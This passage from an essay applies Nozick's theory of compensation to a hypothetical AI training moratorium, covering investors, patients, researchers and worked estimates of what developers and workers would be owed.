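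Advance notice weakens an investor's argument from reliance, but it wouldn't remove any right to compensation the investor had. A government can't cancel people's rights by threatening them in advance, just as a burglar doesn't gain a right to commit a burglary by announcing it a month earlier.

The chance of a ban also lowers the price people pay for shares. Suppose a share will be worth $100 without a ban and $60 with one, and buyers put the chance of a ban at 25%. They should pay about $90. If the ban comes and the government pays them the missing $40, they will have received a $10 discount for a risk they never bore, because the share was worth $100 to them either way. People who live with the danger from AI received no such discount. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company said little about the risks to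 everybody else.

### Paying people to gamble

If investors knew a government would always cover their losses from a ban, they would have less reason to avoid projects that might provoke one. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else would bear the losses.

Suppose a data centre for training costs $10 billion, with a 70% chance of bringing in $13 billion and a 30% chance that a ban will leave it worth $2 billion. On average it is worth $9.7 billion, so a sensible investor doesn't build it. If the government promises to make up any shortfall from the $10 billion cost, the average rises to $12.1 billion and the investor goes ahead. The promise is worth $2.4 billion to the investor, and would be worth twice as much if the chance of a ban were 60%. It therefore gives the most help to the projects that look most likely to need banning. The economists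 Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed in 1984 that landowners who expect full compensation likewise build too much on land the government may take.

Nozick's principle limits this problem because it compensates people only up to the normal situation. The prospect of being brought up to an average income would not lead a billionaire to build a riskier data centre, though it might make a small saver slightly less careful. Suppose two people have $100,000 each. After a ban, the one who spread the money widely might keep $95,000 and get no compensation, while the one who put it all into AI might keep $20,000 and qualify for help. A government could reduce this unfairness by helping only with basic needs.

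A broader guarantee would also change the contracts that companies sign. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $5 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which Rijo reports cost significantly more than comparable long-term capacity. Companies that want to be able to stop quickly have to pay that premium or negotiate a clause like the one in the SpaceX deal. If a government promised to cover long contracts after a ban, developers would have little reason to do either, and a later moratorium would leave many more unpaid bills.

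## Patients and others who would have benefited

Investors who lose money because of a moratorium may earn it back, but a patient who dies waiting for a treatment can't recover anything. Suppose a 45-year-old woman has ALS, a nerve disease that usually kills within two to five years of the first symptoms. Without a moratorium, AI would lead to a cure in three years, while she is still alive. A moratorium would delay the cure to six years, and she would die in the fourth. She has never endangered anyone. If the prohibitors owe a driver his taxi fares, it seems outrageous for them to owe her nothing.

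There may be many people like her. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day. If AI would eventually prevent one in a hundred of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 620,000 more deaths. Nobody could identify these people in advance, but a speed limit also saves lives even though nobody can identify whose.

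### Surgery instead of roulette

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) persuaded many people to take the dangers of AI seriously, so his new paper surprised some of his readers. He thinks that building superintelligence is like a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will die soon without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, and cites Russell among those who make it.

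In the paper, Bostrom considers only what would be best for people alive now. His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. The average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. Bostrom assumes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

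The 97% figure depends on medicine that stops ageing. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Curing every cancer would add perhaps three years, for which the same formula gives 7%.

Bostrom then asks how long it is worth waiting for safety research to reduce the danger. Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year brings it down to 18%, which improves everyone's chances by 2 percentage points. But one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the wait also costs about 2 points. The gain and the cost nearly cancel, and the best delay is about eight months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays for other combinations:

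| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits make sense in this model only if the danger is very high and safety research makes steady but fairly slow progress. If research is fast, the danger soon passes, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. Some results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. For example, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year justifies no delay, but it justifies a delay of 29 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before it.

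Bostrom also thinks that the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the actual system to study, so he would build it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A moratorium on training would instead stop developers before they have the system. He also worries that a government ban could drive the work into military programmes or become permanent by default. But his model often favours some delay, so a patient can't cite it against every pause.

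The paper's averages also hide a conflict between patients and everyone else. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick should want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy, and his formula can show how much sooner. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, an immediate launch is in a person's own interest as long as the risk is below these levels:

| Person | Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk for an immediate launch |
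|---|---|---|
| ALS patient | 2 | 82% |
| Average person | 40 | 19% |
| Healthy young adult | 60 | 13% |

At a risk of 50%, the patient would want to go ahead, but nearly everyone she met in the street would want her to wait. The comparison with surgery fails here because a heart patient accepts the risk of an operation only for himself. A surgeon may not operate on a whole town just because the average resident would live longer.

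The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström wouldn't require everyone on Earth to agree, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. And many people care about future generations, whose interests Bostrom's paper leaves out.

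Nozick would have gone further, since he didn't think a majority could give away the rights of the minority. He discussed a similar analogy, in which people put up with some pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later. He denied that a society may likewise impose costs on some of its members for the greater good, because at the dentist the person who bears the pain is also the one who benefits. Bostrom can answer that superintelligence might improve most people's own prospects, but at a risk of 50% it would not improve the healthy young adult's, and that person hasn't agreed to take the chance for the patient's sake.

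In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader predicted that people would cite its calculations to argue for going faster, despite the paper's disclaimer that it supports no particular policy. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the paper's narrow stance all things considered, and was examining one part of a more plausible view. The paper makes a good case that delay would lead to deaths, but it doesn't try to show that anyone owes anything to the people who would die.

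### Designing a drug and testing it

The number of lives lost to a pause depends partly on how much AI is speeding up medicine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes general-purpose models designing new proteins, a task that normally requires specialised software. Many drugs are proteins that work by binding to a particular target in the body, and the company found evidence of binding for all five targets it tried.

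The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, and that specialised models then supplied their chemical sequences and picked the candidates for testing. In the laboratory, 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%, but the comparison is rough because the experiments were different. GPT-6.2 had more success altering proteins that already worked, with 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies still binding to their targets. On a computer test of design, OpenAI's latest internal model scored 43.7% against RFdiffusion's 27.8%, but nobody has yet confirmed those designs in a laboratory.

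AI is also taking over some of biologists' analysis. OpenAI's life-science model GPT-Rosalind passed about 75% of the tasks in BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*. General models have improved quickly since then.

A protein that binds to its target is still far from being a medicine. BIO, the American biotechnology trade group, found that between 2011 and 2020 only about 8% of drugs that entered human trials won approval, and that the successful ones took an average of 10.5 years to get from the first trial to approval. Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease, and had a candidate about 18 months after finding the biological target. The company then took more than four years to publish results from a 12-week trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo.

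Better-designed drugs might fail less often in trials. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 80–90% of molecules discovered with AI had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. That is higher than the usual rate. But about 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and that is close to the usual rate. Their sample was small and ended in 2023, before today's models existed.

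Trials needn't always take a decade. American regulators approved imatinib, a leukaemia drug, less than three years after its first human trial because it worked so well. In January 2020, Moderna finalised the design of its Covid vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, and regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of that time, even in an emergency. AI may help to find suitable volunteers and predict side effects, but researchers still have to observe how a drug affects people, and it could take many years to show that a treatment meant to slow ageing works.

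Bostrom accepts that trials would slow the benefits of AI that falls just short of superintelligence, but in his main model the death rate drops as soon as superintelligence arrives. Adding a ten-year wait for treatment to his simplest calculation lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97.1% to 96.4%. About 22% of people would die during the wait, but the drop is small because the survivors would still gain more than a thousand years each.

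The time a drug spends in trials greatly affects who a pause would harm. If AI finds a cure for ALS next year and trials take ten more, a 45-year-old who has the disease now will probably die with or without a moratorium. A one-year pause would mainly harm people who will be ill in about eleven years, most of whom are healthy today. The 45-year-old's own claim to compensation is strongest if she could have taken the drug during its trials. Her loss also depends on what the pause covers. Specialised tools such as RFdiffusion need far less computing power than the limit in the Sanders–Casar bill, and researchers could keep using the general models they already have, so she can blame a moratorium only for delaying cures that need a more capable model.

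### The researcher who keeps the drug

Suppose a moratorium does prevent her from getting the cure. Nozick considered a similar case in his discussion of property in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (pp. 178–182). He held that people may take unowned things for themselves as long as this doesn't leave others worse off, a condition he adapted from Locke. Someone may not take over the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals, and refuses to sell it except on his own terms, wrongs nobody, because the sick are no worse off than if he had never made it and the chemicals are still available to everyone.

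Nozick wrote in the same passage that a right to life isn't a right to whatever a person needs to live, since other people may own those things. At most, it is a right "to have or strive for" them without violating anyone else's rights. He also rejected the philosopher Bernard Williams's view that medical care should be distributed according to need, because it ignores the doctors who provide the care. So the woman with ALS can't demand that Anthropic train a model for her. If the company chooses to delay training for six weeks, it doesn't violate her rights, just as a researcher who takes a long holiday doesn't.

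Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini have already gone to court over something similar. They sued the companies behind these products on 18 September 2026, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly on 12 September, when Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown and the leaders of the other three publicly supported him. They argue that this reduces the value of their subscriptions, and want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They object only to competitors agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down by itself, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

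The subscribers' case rests on antitrust law, and Nozick's theory gives them little help. If one researcher may keep a drug to himself, it is hard to see why four researchers should be forbidden from promising each other to do the same. The subscribers also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, so a win would do little for customers who lose out under a moratorium imposed by law.

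Under the moratorium, unlike in Nozick's example, the researcher wants to make the drug and somebody else stops him. Nozick excused his researcher because the sick are no worse off than if that researcher had never existed. The people who impose the moratorium can't use that excuse, because if they had never existed, the sick would have been cured.

Supporters of a pause don't necessarily violate the rights of a patient who dies because of it. Nozick held that someone could buy a researcher's entire supply of a drug without doing wrong. By the same reasoning, supporters of a pause could pay every AI company to stop training, and the patient would have no complaint against them, even though she would still die. A moratorium differs because it involves force, but that force is used against the companies, not the patient.

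This is hard to accept in simpler cases. Suppose a man is about to row out to a drowning swimmer, and a stranger on the pier holds him back. The swimmer had no right to be rescued, but most people would say the stranger had done something terrible to the swimmer as well as to the rower. American law is largely consistent with this view, and can hold people liable for intentionally preventing someone else from giving life-saving help. Now suppose the boat might run over children playing in the water. The stranger may be right to stop it. If Nozick's principle covered this case at all, the stranger would owe the rower compensation for any disadvantage he suffered, but would owe the swimmer nothing.

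A defender of Nozick might say that nobody has a claim to a benefit that depends on endangering other people. But this would also rule out compensating the driver with epilepsy, who endangers other people by driving to work. The only important difference left is that the driver is prevented from doing something himself, while the swimmer is waiting for someone else to act. This difference matters to Nozick because he thought rights protect people's control over their own lives. That is a respectable reason for refusing to compensate a disappointed customer, but it seems much too weak to justify ignoring a death, so anyone who accepts the principle should be uneasy about how narrowly Nozick drew it.

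### If the law forbids patients to use AI

The patient has a much better case if the law restricts her directly. Suppose it becomes a crime to run an unapproved frontier model, or to pay somebody else to run one, and she wants to use such a model to design a treatment for herself. The government would then be punishing her for striving for what she needs to live, not just leaving her to wait for help. If the model might escape her control and harm others, but might not, her position is very similar to the driver's.

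To have a claim, she must still be below the normal situation. She is, because most people in a rich country can expect to live well past 45, and the ban deprives her of what may be her only chance to do the same. The prohibitors could argue that people with ALS normally die of it, because no cure exists, so the ban leaves her where she would have been anyway. But this takes too narrow a view of what is normal. The argument is much stronger against a healthy man of 90 who wants to use AI to become young again. Dying at 90 is normal, so the ban may deprive him of centuries of life without disadvantaging him in Nozick's sense.

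Bostrom would object to treating the two so differently. He discusses the view he calls "full cup", on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer brings little benefit. He thinks this view is plausible mainly because old people today are often ill and lonely. If AI restored their health, another decade could be worth as much at 90 as at 30. He may be right about the value of those years, but their value doesn't make them part of the normal situation.

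Governments already stop patients from taking drugs that might save them. Abigail Burroughs, an American student with head and neck cancer, died in 2001 at 21 after failing to get an experimental drug that her doctor thought might help. Regulators approved the drug for that kind of cancer five years later. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which argued that terminally ill patients have a constitutional right to buy drugs that have passed the first phase of trials. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed in 2006, but the full court rejected the claim eight to two in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007).

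The alliance had appealed to the right of self-defence and to the law against interfering with a rescue. The majority replied that a drug which has passed only the first phase of trials hasn't been shown to work, so nobody can say a patient needs it to survive. The two dissenting judges thought the government was preventing people from trying to save their own lives. The majority's objection would apply more strongly to a patient who wants an AI system, because the system might design a drug for her but hasn't yet done so.

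In 2018, Congress passed the Right to Try Act, which gave dying patients a legal route to some unapproved drugs but didn't require companies to supply them. The law therefore closely follows Nozick's distinction, because it removes an obstacle between patients and willing researchers without forcing unwilling ones to help.

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan goes much further in *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017). Doctors must respect a competent patient's decision to refuse treatment, even if refusing will kill her, because it is her body and she usually knows best what matters in her life. Flanigan argues that the same reasons give the patient a right to take a drug that officials consider too dangerous. Regulators could still test drugs and publish warnings, but they shouldn't stop informed adults from taking them. Nozick's view of consent leads to much the same conclusion. A patient who takes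 a risky pill crosses nobody else's boundary, so the government has no right to stop her, whether or not it compensates her.

Neither argument applies as easily to frontier AI, because the danger extends to people other than the patient. Flanigan makes an exception for antibiotics, since overusing them breeds resistant bacteria that can kill other people. In this respect, a frontier model is more like an antibiotic than an experimental cancer drug. A government can therefore justify keeping the patient from the model more easily than keeping her from the pill. But because it would be forbidding her something that only might harm others, it could owe her compensation.

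### Compensating someone who is dying

It is unclear how anyone could pay such a debt. If the prohibitors wait to see whether the patient dies, it will be too late to compensate her, and paying her family would not compensate her either. Nozick noticed a related problem. A rule that permits an act only if the victim is compensated in effect forbids the act when nothing could compensate the victim. Applied to the patient, this rule would mean that a government could never stop her from using a dangerous model, however many people it put at risk.

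Few people would accept that, and the principle doesn't clearly require it. When the government stops her, she loses a chance of saving her life, and the government can offer her something for that chance while she is still alive. Suppose 1,000 patients would each have had a 5% chance of finding a treatment with the model. About 50 of them will die because of the ban, and nobody will know which. The government could give something to all 1,000, much as Nozick imagined paying everyone exposed to a risk.

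Money may be worth little to a person with two years to live. A place in a drug trial, better nursing or a supervised session with the model would be worth more, and an exemption for medical AI could serve as compensation in kind. But if the ban takes away a real chance of decades of life, these substitutes will often be inadequate. The government should then admit that it is imposing a loss it can't fully compensate, and justify that loss by the scale of the danger.

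A moratorium protects patients too, and the prohibitors might want to subtract the value of that protection from what they owe. But the protection isn't worth much to someone close to death. Suppose that without the moratorium, the patient with two years left would have a 3% chance of a cure that gave her 30 more years, and a 1% chance of dying almost immediately in an AI catastrophe. The moratorium takes away about 11 months of expected life and gives back about a week. She may care far more about her children's safety than about that week, as Bostrom recognises, and might even support the moratorium for their sake. But under Nozick's objective standard, the government has no obvious way to count her love for her children as part of her compensation.

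For a healthy 30-year-old with 50 years left, the same 1% risk means losing about six months of expected life. That person may one day need a cure that a short moratorium has delayed, but the chance of falling ill and dying during the delay is small. If the danger is anywhere near 1%, most healthy people would gain more from the moratorium than they lost, so they would have no claim to compensation.

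## How large the debt could be

Under one set of assumptions about the AI industry, a six-month moratorium would create a debt of about $12 million by one measure of compensation and about $120 billion by another. Estimating the debt therefore requires first deciding which losses count.

The smallest of the three measures of compensation covers only disadvantage. Full compensation makes up the whole loss, and Nozick described it as barely enough to make the person say afterwards that they were glad it happened. Market compensation, the price the person would have got by bargaining beforehand, is usually the largest.

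### What a laboratory could charge for stopping

Suppose a company wants a farmer's field for a data centre. The farmer would accept $1 million and the company would pay up to $5 million, so any price in between leaves both better off. If the company could simply take the field and pay full compensation, the farmer would get $1 million and the company would keep the whole $4 million gain. Nozick thought this unfair (pp. 63–65). He argued that the farmer should get market compensation, and that the best way to find the amount is to let them bargain.

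Suppose a laboratory plans a dangerous training run. Stopping would cost it $5 billion, and each of 130 million American households would pay up to $200 to make it stop, or $26 billion altogether. If the laboratory could bargain as the farmer does, it could hold out for nearly $26 billion. Nozick would allow it full compensation at most (p. 84), and the fee it could have charged for stopping is not part of its loss, so its claim can't be more than $5 billion.

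The person who buys the farmer's land gains a field, while the households gain only the safety they would have had if the laboratory had never planned the run. Nozick compared this to a protection racket, whose customers pay to be as safe as they would be if the racketeers had left them alone. The laboratory could also raise its price by making its plans more frightening, without offering anything more in return. And if a dozen laboratories all had to stop before anyone was safe, the last one to sign could demand most of the money.

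Whether an exchange is productive also depends on the seller's motive. If Nozick's neighbour truly wants his ugly building, paying him to give it up is productive, because he would otherwise build it. If he drew up the plans only to collect a payment, the exchange is unproductive, because he would drop the idea if everyone knew that such payments were impossible, and the buyer would be no worse off.

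Most AI laboratories truly want to train their models, but their plans endanger people, unlike the building in Nozick's example. In such cases, Nozick required compensation only for disadvantages (p. 86). Within two pages, he had moved from full compensation to an amount that may be much smaller. This change accounts for most of the difference between the two sums for AI.

A firm that plans a dangerous model only so that someone will buy it out is owed nothing on any of Nozick's measures. For example, a company with no customers might announce an enormous training run without safety tests and offer to cancel it for $2 billion. It would give up nothing it wanted by cancelling. Even if it had spent $100 million on chips to make the threat believable, the public wouldn't have to refund that money, because the company spent it to extract a payment.

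Compensation is harder to calculate when motives are mixed. Nozick considered an author who discovers a secret about somebody while researching a book. The author may charge for leaving the secret out, but only as much as the omission would reduce the royalties. If the book would earn $80,000 with the secret and $50,000 without it, the author may ask for $30,000, even if the subject would pay a million. In the same way, a developer could count the profit it expected from customers but not the money it hoped the public would pay it to stop. If it had planned a modest model and made the plan more dangerous to get more compensation, only the modest model's profits would count. Contracts and budgets from before anyone mentioned compensation would be the best evidence of what it had honestly planned.

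A laboratory might argue that the public is better off because it exists, since millions of people use its products. Nozick told readers to ignore the possibility that someone might sell a real good to a person he generally harms, but this is the usual case for AI companies. The comparison still works if the baseline is a world in which the laboratory never planned this particular run, rather than one in which the laboratory never existed. Its customers have already paid for the products they use, and owe nothing extra for being spared a danger.

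### The cost of a substitute

Nozick never wrote his measure of disadvantage as a formula, but pages 111 and 112 contain the parts of one. He began with the driver with epilepsy. The prohibitors owe him only the cost of his taxis minus what he used to spend on the car. In general terms, this is the cost of the substitute, *S*, minus the costs the ban saves him, *C*.

On the next page, Nozick also subtracted what the person can spare without disadvantage. If that amount is *R*, the payment is *S* − *C* − *R*, or zero if the result is negative, so a rich driver who loses his licence doesn't owe the prohibitors money.

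If taxis cost $9,000 a year, the car cost $6,000, and the driver can spare $1,000 without disadvantage, he should get $2,000. Someone who read only as far as page 111 would give him $3,000, his entire extra expense, which would be full compensation if he didn't mind giving up driving. The lower figure agrees with measuring disadvantage as the distance below the normal situation, because the driver was $1,000 above normal before the ban and losing $3,000 leaves him $2,000 below.

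| Driver | Taxis | Cash saved | Can spare | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a garage for repairs | $9,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Does his own repairs | $9,000 | $4,500 | $1,000 | $3,500 |
| Still owes $2,000 a year on the car | $9,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Has a large income | $9,000 | $6,000 | $20,000 | $0 |

The driver who does his own repairs gets more compensation because the ban mainly saves him time, which he can't use to pay for taxis. Nozick made this point about independents, who mostly spend time and effort on enforcing their rights and so save little cash when an agency stops them. The driver with a car loan illustrates a related point that Nozick didn't discuss, which is that only costs that stop can reduce the payment. An AI start-up that has to keep paying for chips it may no longer use has saved nothing on them.

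The formula is less exact than it looks, because *R*, the amount a person can spare without disadvantage, depends on what the normal situation is, and Nozick left that question open. The formula does at least limit the disagreement to the value of *R*.

A researcher who loses a job under a moratorium could use the same formula. Suppose retraining and living costs until the next job come to $60,000. The researcher spends $10,000 less on commuting and childcare, and has $20,000 in savings to spare. The prohibitors would then owe the researcher $30,000, but they would owe nothing to a colleague with $500,000 in the bank.

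### Paying without cash

Prohibitors may also remove part of the disadvantage directly and pay cash only for what remains. Suppose the driver's town runs a shared minibus that costs $7,500 per passenger. Nozick would let the town charge him the $6,000 he no longer spends on a car. The town then pays $1,500 instead of $2,000, and the driver still gets to work.

For AI researchers, the obvious compensation in kind is another job. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that when the company delayed its next model, it moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that included alignment. A government could hire displaced researchers for similar work. Hiring 500 of them at $150,000 each would cost $75 million a year. That is much more than a few months of living costs, but the public would get safety research in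 return, which it might have wanted to fund anyway.

Students and small laboratories may need chips more than cash. A project that uses 16 H100s for 500 hours needs 8,000 chip-hours, which would cost $20,000 at an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour. Free computing time at a public centre would meet the same need. It might also be cheap to provide, because a ban on large training runs would leave some chips idle.

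Exempting medical AI from a moratorium would help both the people who build it and the patients waiting for it. But the exemption would need to exclude general models above the cap that developers merely call medical, since training those would bring back the danger that justified the moratorium. Giving hospitals and drug researchers supervised access to existing models avoids that problem, though it would help less for patients whose cure depends on a better model.

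Compensation could also pay for liability insurance. Suppose a law bans a risky activity only for people who have no such insurance. Those whom the ban disadvantages have a claim to compensation, and they could spend the money on insurance, which would make the activity legal for them again. Nozick remarked with surprise that a libertarian argument had led to public insurance for people who can't afford it. He meant this for people who pose only normal danger to others, so it might apply to a student with a small cluster, but it wouldn't apply to a frontier laboratory, even if an insurer were willing to cover one.

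### Why $3 trillion in commitments is not a loss

A company that opposed a moratorium could point to how much large technology companies have already committed to spend. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, most of it on AI, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). This consists of $1.3 trillion in leases that have not yet begun and $1.9 trillion in other orders. *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (Axios, 2026) reports a similar figure from Morgan Stanley, which counted seven companies and found another $770 billion of debt and leases already on their balance sheets.

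A commitment is a promise to pay for something, so a company that commits $10 billion to a data centre loses money only if the building turns out to be worth less to it than the price. A lease that hasn't started doesn't yet count as a debt in the company's accounts, because the company hasn't received the building. Murugaboopathy, writing for Reuters, warned that if demand for AI computing falls short, these companies could go on paying for costly capacity that they would find hard to shed.

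Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have spent $1.1 trillion on AI infrastructure since 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026). That money would not count as a loss from a moratorium, because the companies would still have the buildings and chips. They could lose some of the use they had hoped to make of them.

An estimate can also easily count the same loss twice. OpenAI and Anthropic account for over $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that the large cloud companies hold, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. Suppose Anthropic has promised a cloud company $10 billion for chips that a ban leaves idle. If Anthropic pays, it loses $10 billion and the cloud company loses nothing. If Anthropic breaks the contract, the cloud company loses up to $10 billion. Counting a $10 billion loss for each company would overstate the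 total in either case.

We can estimate the losses from the commitments, which total $3.2 trillion in leases and orders. Stanciuc notes that some of this, such as Meta's hardware and some content deals, is not for data centres, so we assume that a fifth is for other things. Some leases last 30 years and some orders only months, so we assume that payments run evenly over ten years. About half of OpenAI's computing goes to research and training, but the cloud companies also have many other customers, so we assume that a quarter of the capacity would have served the forbidden training, and that half of that quarter could switch to running existing models. The consultancy Gartner has warned that much of the spending may never pay off, so we assume that a quarter of the remaining capacity would have sat idle anyway.

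| What remains | Six months | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments for AI | $2,560 billion | $2,560 billion |
| Payments that fall within the moratorium | $128 billion | $1,280 billion |
| Payments for the forbidden training | $32 billion | $320 billion |
| Payments for capacity with no other use | $16 billion | $160 billion |
| Payments wasted only because of the ban | $12 billion | $120 billion |

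These fractions are guesses that someone with access to the contracts could improve. But even if the last figure for a five-year ban were three times too low, the loss would be about a ninth of the headline number.

Share prices need the same care. Constantin reported that Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first morning of trading. By the end of the day its shares had fallen from $111.50 to just over $97, although no government had banned anything (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower value at that closing price than *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (Inquisitr, 2026) gives at the lower offer price. This is probably because the higher figure is "fully diluted", meaning that it includes shares the company may still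 have to issue, to employees for example. Counted that way, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close, about $260 billion less than at the opening.

Whole industries can lose value this way too. Fortune (2026) reported that worries about AI and weak jobs data helped cut nearly $1 trillion from the value of software and services shares early in 2026. If a moratorium had begun then, shareholders would surely have blamed it for their losses. A government offering full compensation would have to work out what the shares would have been worth without the moratorium, rather than just compare prices before and after it began.

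### Six weeks for a company, three days for the world

Some of the gains that a moratorium appears to destroy would only be delayed. A developer that expected $10 billion of profit in 2028 and gets it in 2029 loses a year's return on the money. At a 10% annual return, the delayed profit is worth about $9.1 billion in 2028, so full compensation is roughly $900 million. But the length of a pause is a poor guide to how long the gains will be delayed.

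The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic continued its other research during the delay, and its competitors didn't stop.

A six-week delay could matter a good deal to Anthropic, which might lose customers to a rival that releases a better model first. Much of Anthropic's loss would be the rival's gain, and the public would wait only a few days longer for whatever advanced AI brings, good or bad. If a government imposed the same delay on Anthropic alone, full compensation would have to cover what Anthropic lost to its rivals, but it should not include six weeks of delayed medical research for the whole world.

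If a moratorium stopped every developer, each would lose less than it would by stopping alone, because none would fall behind the others, but the public would wait much longer. An American ban would not stop foreign developers, however, so American companies could still lose ground to them. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. After a six-month ban, foreign rivals might only just have caught up, but after five years they could have taken many customers permanently.

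A rule can also delay AI progress by more than the waiting period it sets. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants the law to require would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Presumably the waits add up because each generation of models helps to build the next. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. Still, they are a reason not to estimate the debt by multiplying a company's daily profit by the number of days in the statute.

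### A worked example

Take an American moratorium on training above the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, under which developers may go on selling their existing models. The figures below rest on these assumptions:

- American developers' frontier AI businesses are worth $4 trillion in all, and half of that depends on models the ban would stop.
- A tenth of the delay would have happened anyway, because of voluntary pauses, late chips or shortages of power. This leaves 0.45 years of extra delay from the shorter ban and 4.5 years from the longer one.
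- Profits that arrive a year late are worth 10% less for each year, compounded.
- Developers lose no future profits for good after six months, but foreign rivals keep a quarter of them after five years.
- The ban stops the work of 20,000 employees of large developers, and of 10,000 people in start-ups, universities and small laboratories.
- American households would pay up to $1,000 each for a six-month pause and $20,000 each for a five-year one. In a free bargain, they and the developers would split the gain equally.

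The $4 trillion is a round number, and Anthropic would make up somewhat less than half of it. Share prices already reflect the chance that a company fails, so the total needs no further deduction for that risk.

Developers lose $2 trillion × (1 − *k* / 1.1^*t*), where *t* is the extra delay in years and *k* is the share of future profits they eventually receive. For a six-month pause, *t* is 0.45, *k* is 1 and the loss is about $84 billion. For a five-year pause, *t* is 4.5, *k* is 0.75 and the loss is about $1,023 billion. About $698 billion of that comes from the delay alone, and the rest from customers who never come back.

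Developers' market compensation lies between their loss and the most that households would pay. If 130 million households would each pay up to $1,000 for a six-month pause, their total limit would be $130 billion. Developers would lose $84 billion, so the half-way price is $107 billion. If households would pay only $500 each, their total of $65 billion would not cover the developers' loss, so no price would suit both sides and the training would continue. For a five-year pause, developers would lose $1,023 billion and households would pay up to $2,600 billion, so the half-way price is about $1,812 billion.

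The employees' pay averages $400,000 a year, excluding shares to avoid counting them twice. In a six-month ban, most keep their jobs or move to other projects, and the average loss is $20,000. In a five-year ban, they move to jobs that pay 40% less and lose $800,000 each. People in small laboratories lose an average of $10,000 in the short ban and $200,000 in the long one. In the short ban, 1% of the employees and 2% of the people in small laboratories fall below the normal situation. In the long one, these figures rise to 10% and 30% because savings run out and skills go stale. Each person who falls below the normal situation gets the $30,000 from the researcher's example in the short ban, and $100,000 in the long one.

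| Claimant | Disadvantage only | Full compensation | Market compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six months** | | | |
| Developers and their shareholders | $0 | $84 billion | $107 billion |
| Companies paying for idle computing | $0 | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Employees of large developers | $6 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| People in small laboratories | $6 million | $100 million | $100 million |
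| Total | $12 million | $96.5 billion | $119.5 billion |
| **Five years** | | | |
| Developers and their shareholders | $0 | $1,023 billion | $1,812 billion |
| Companies paying for idle computing | $0 | $120 billion | $120 billion |
| Employees of large developers | $200 million | $16 billion | $16 billion |
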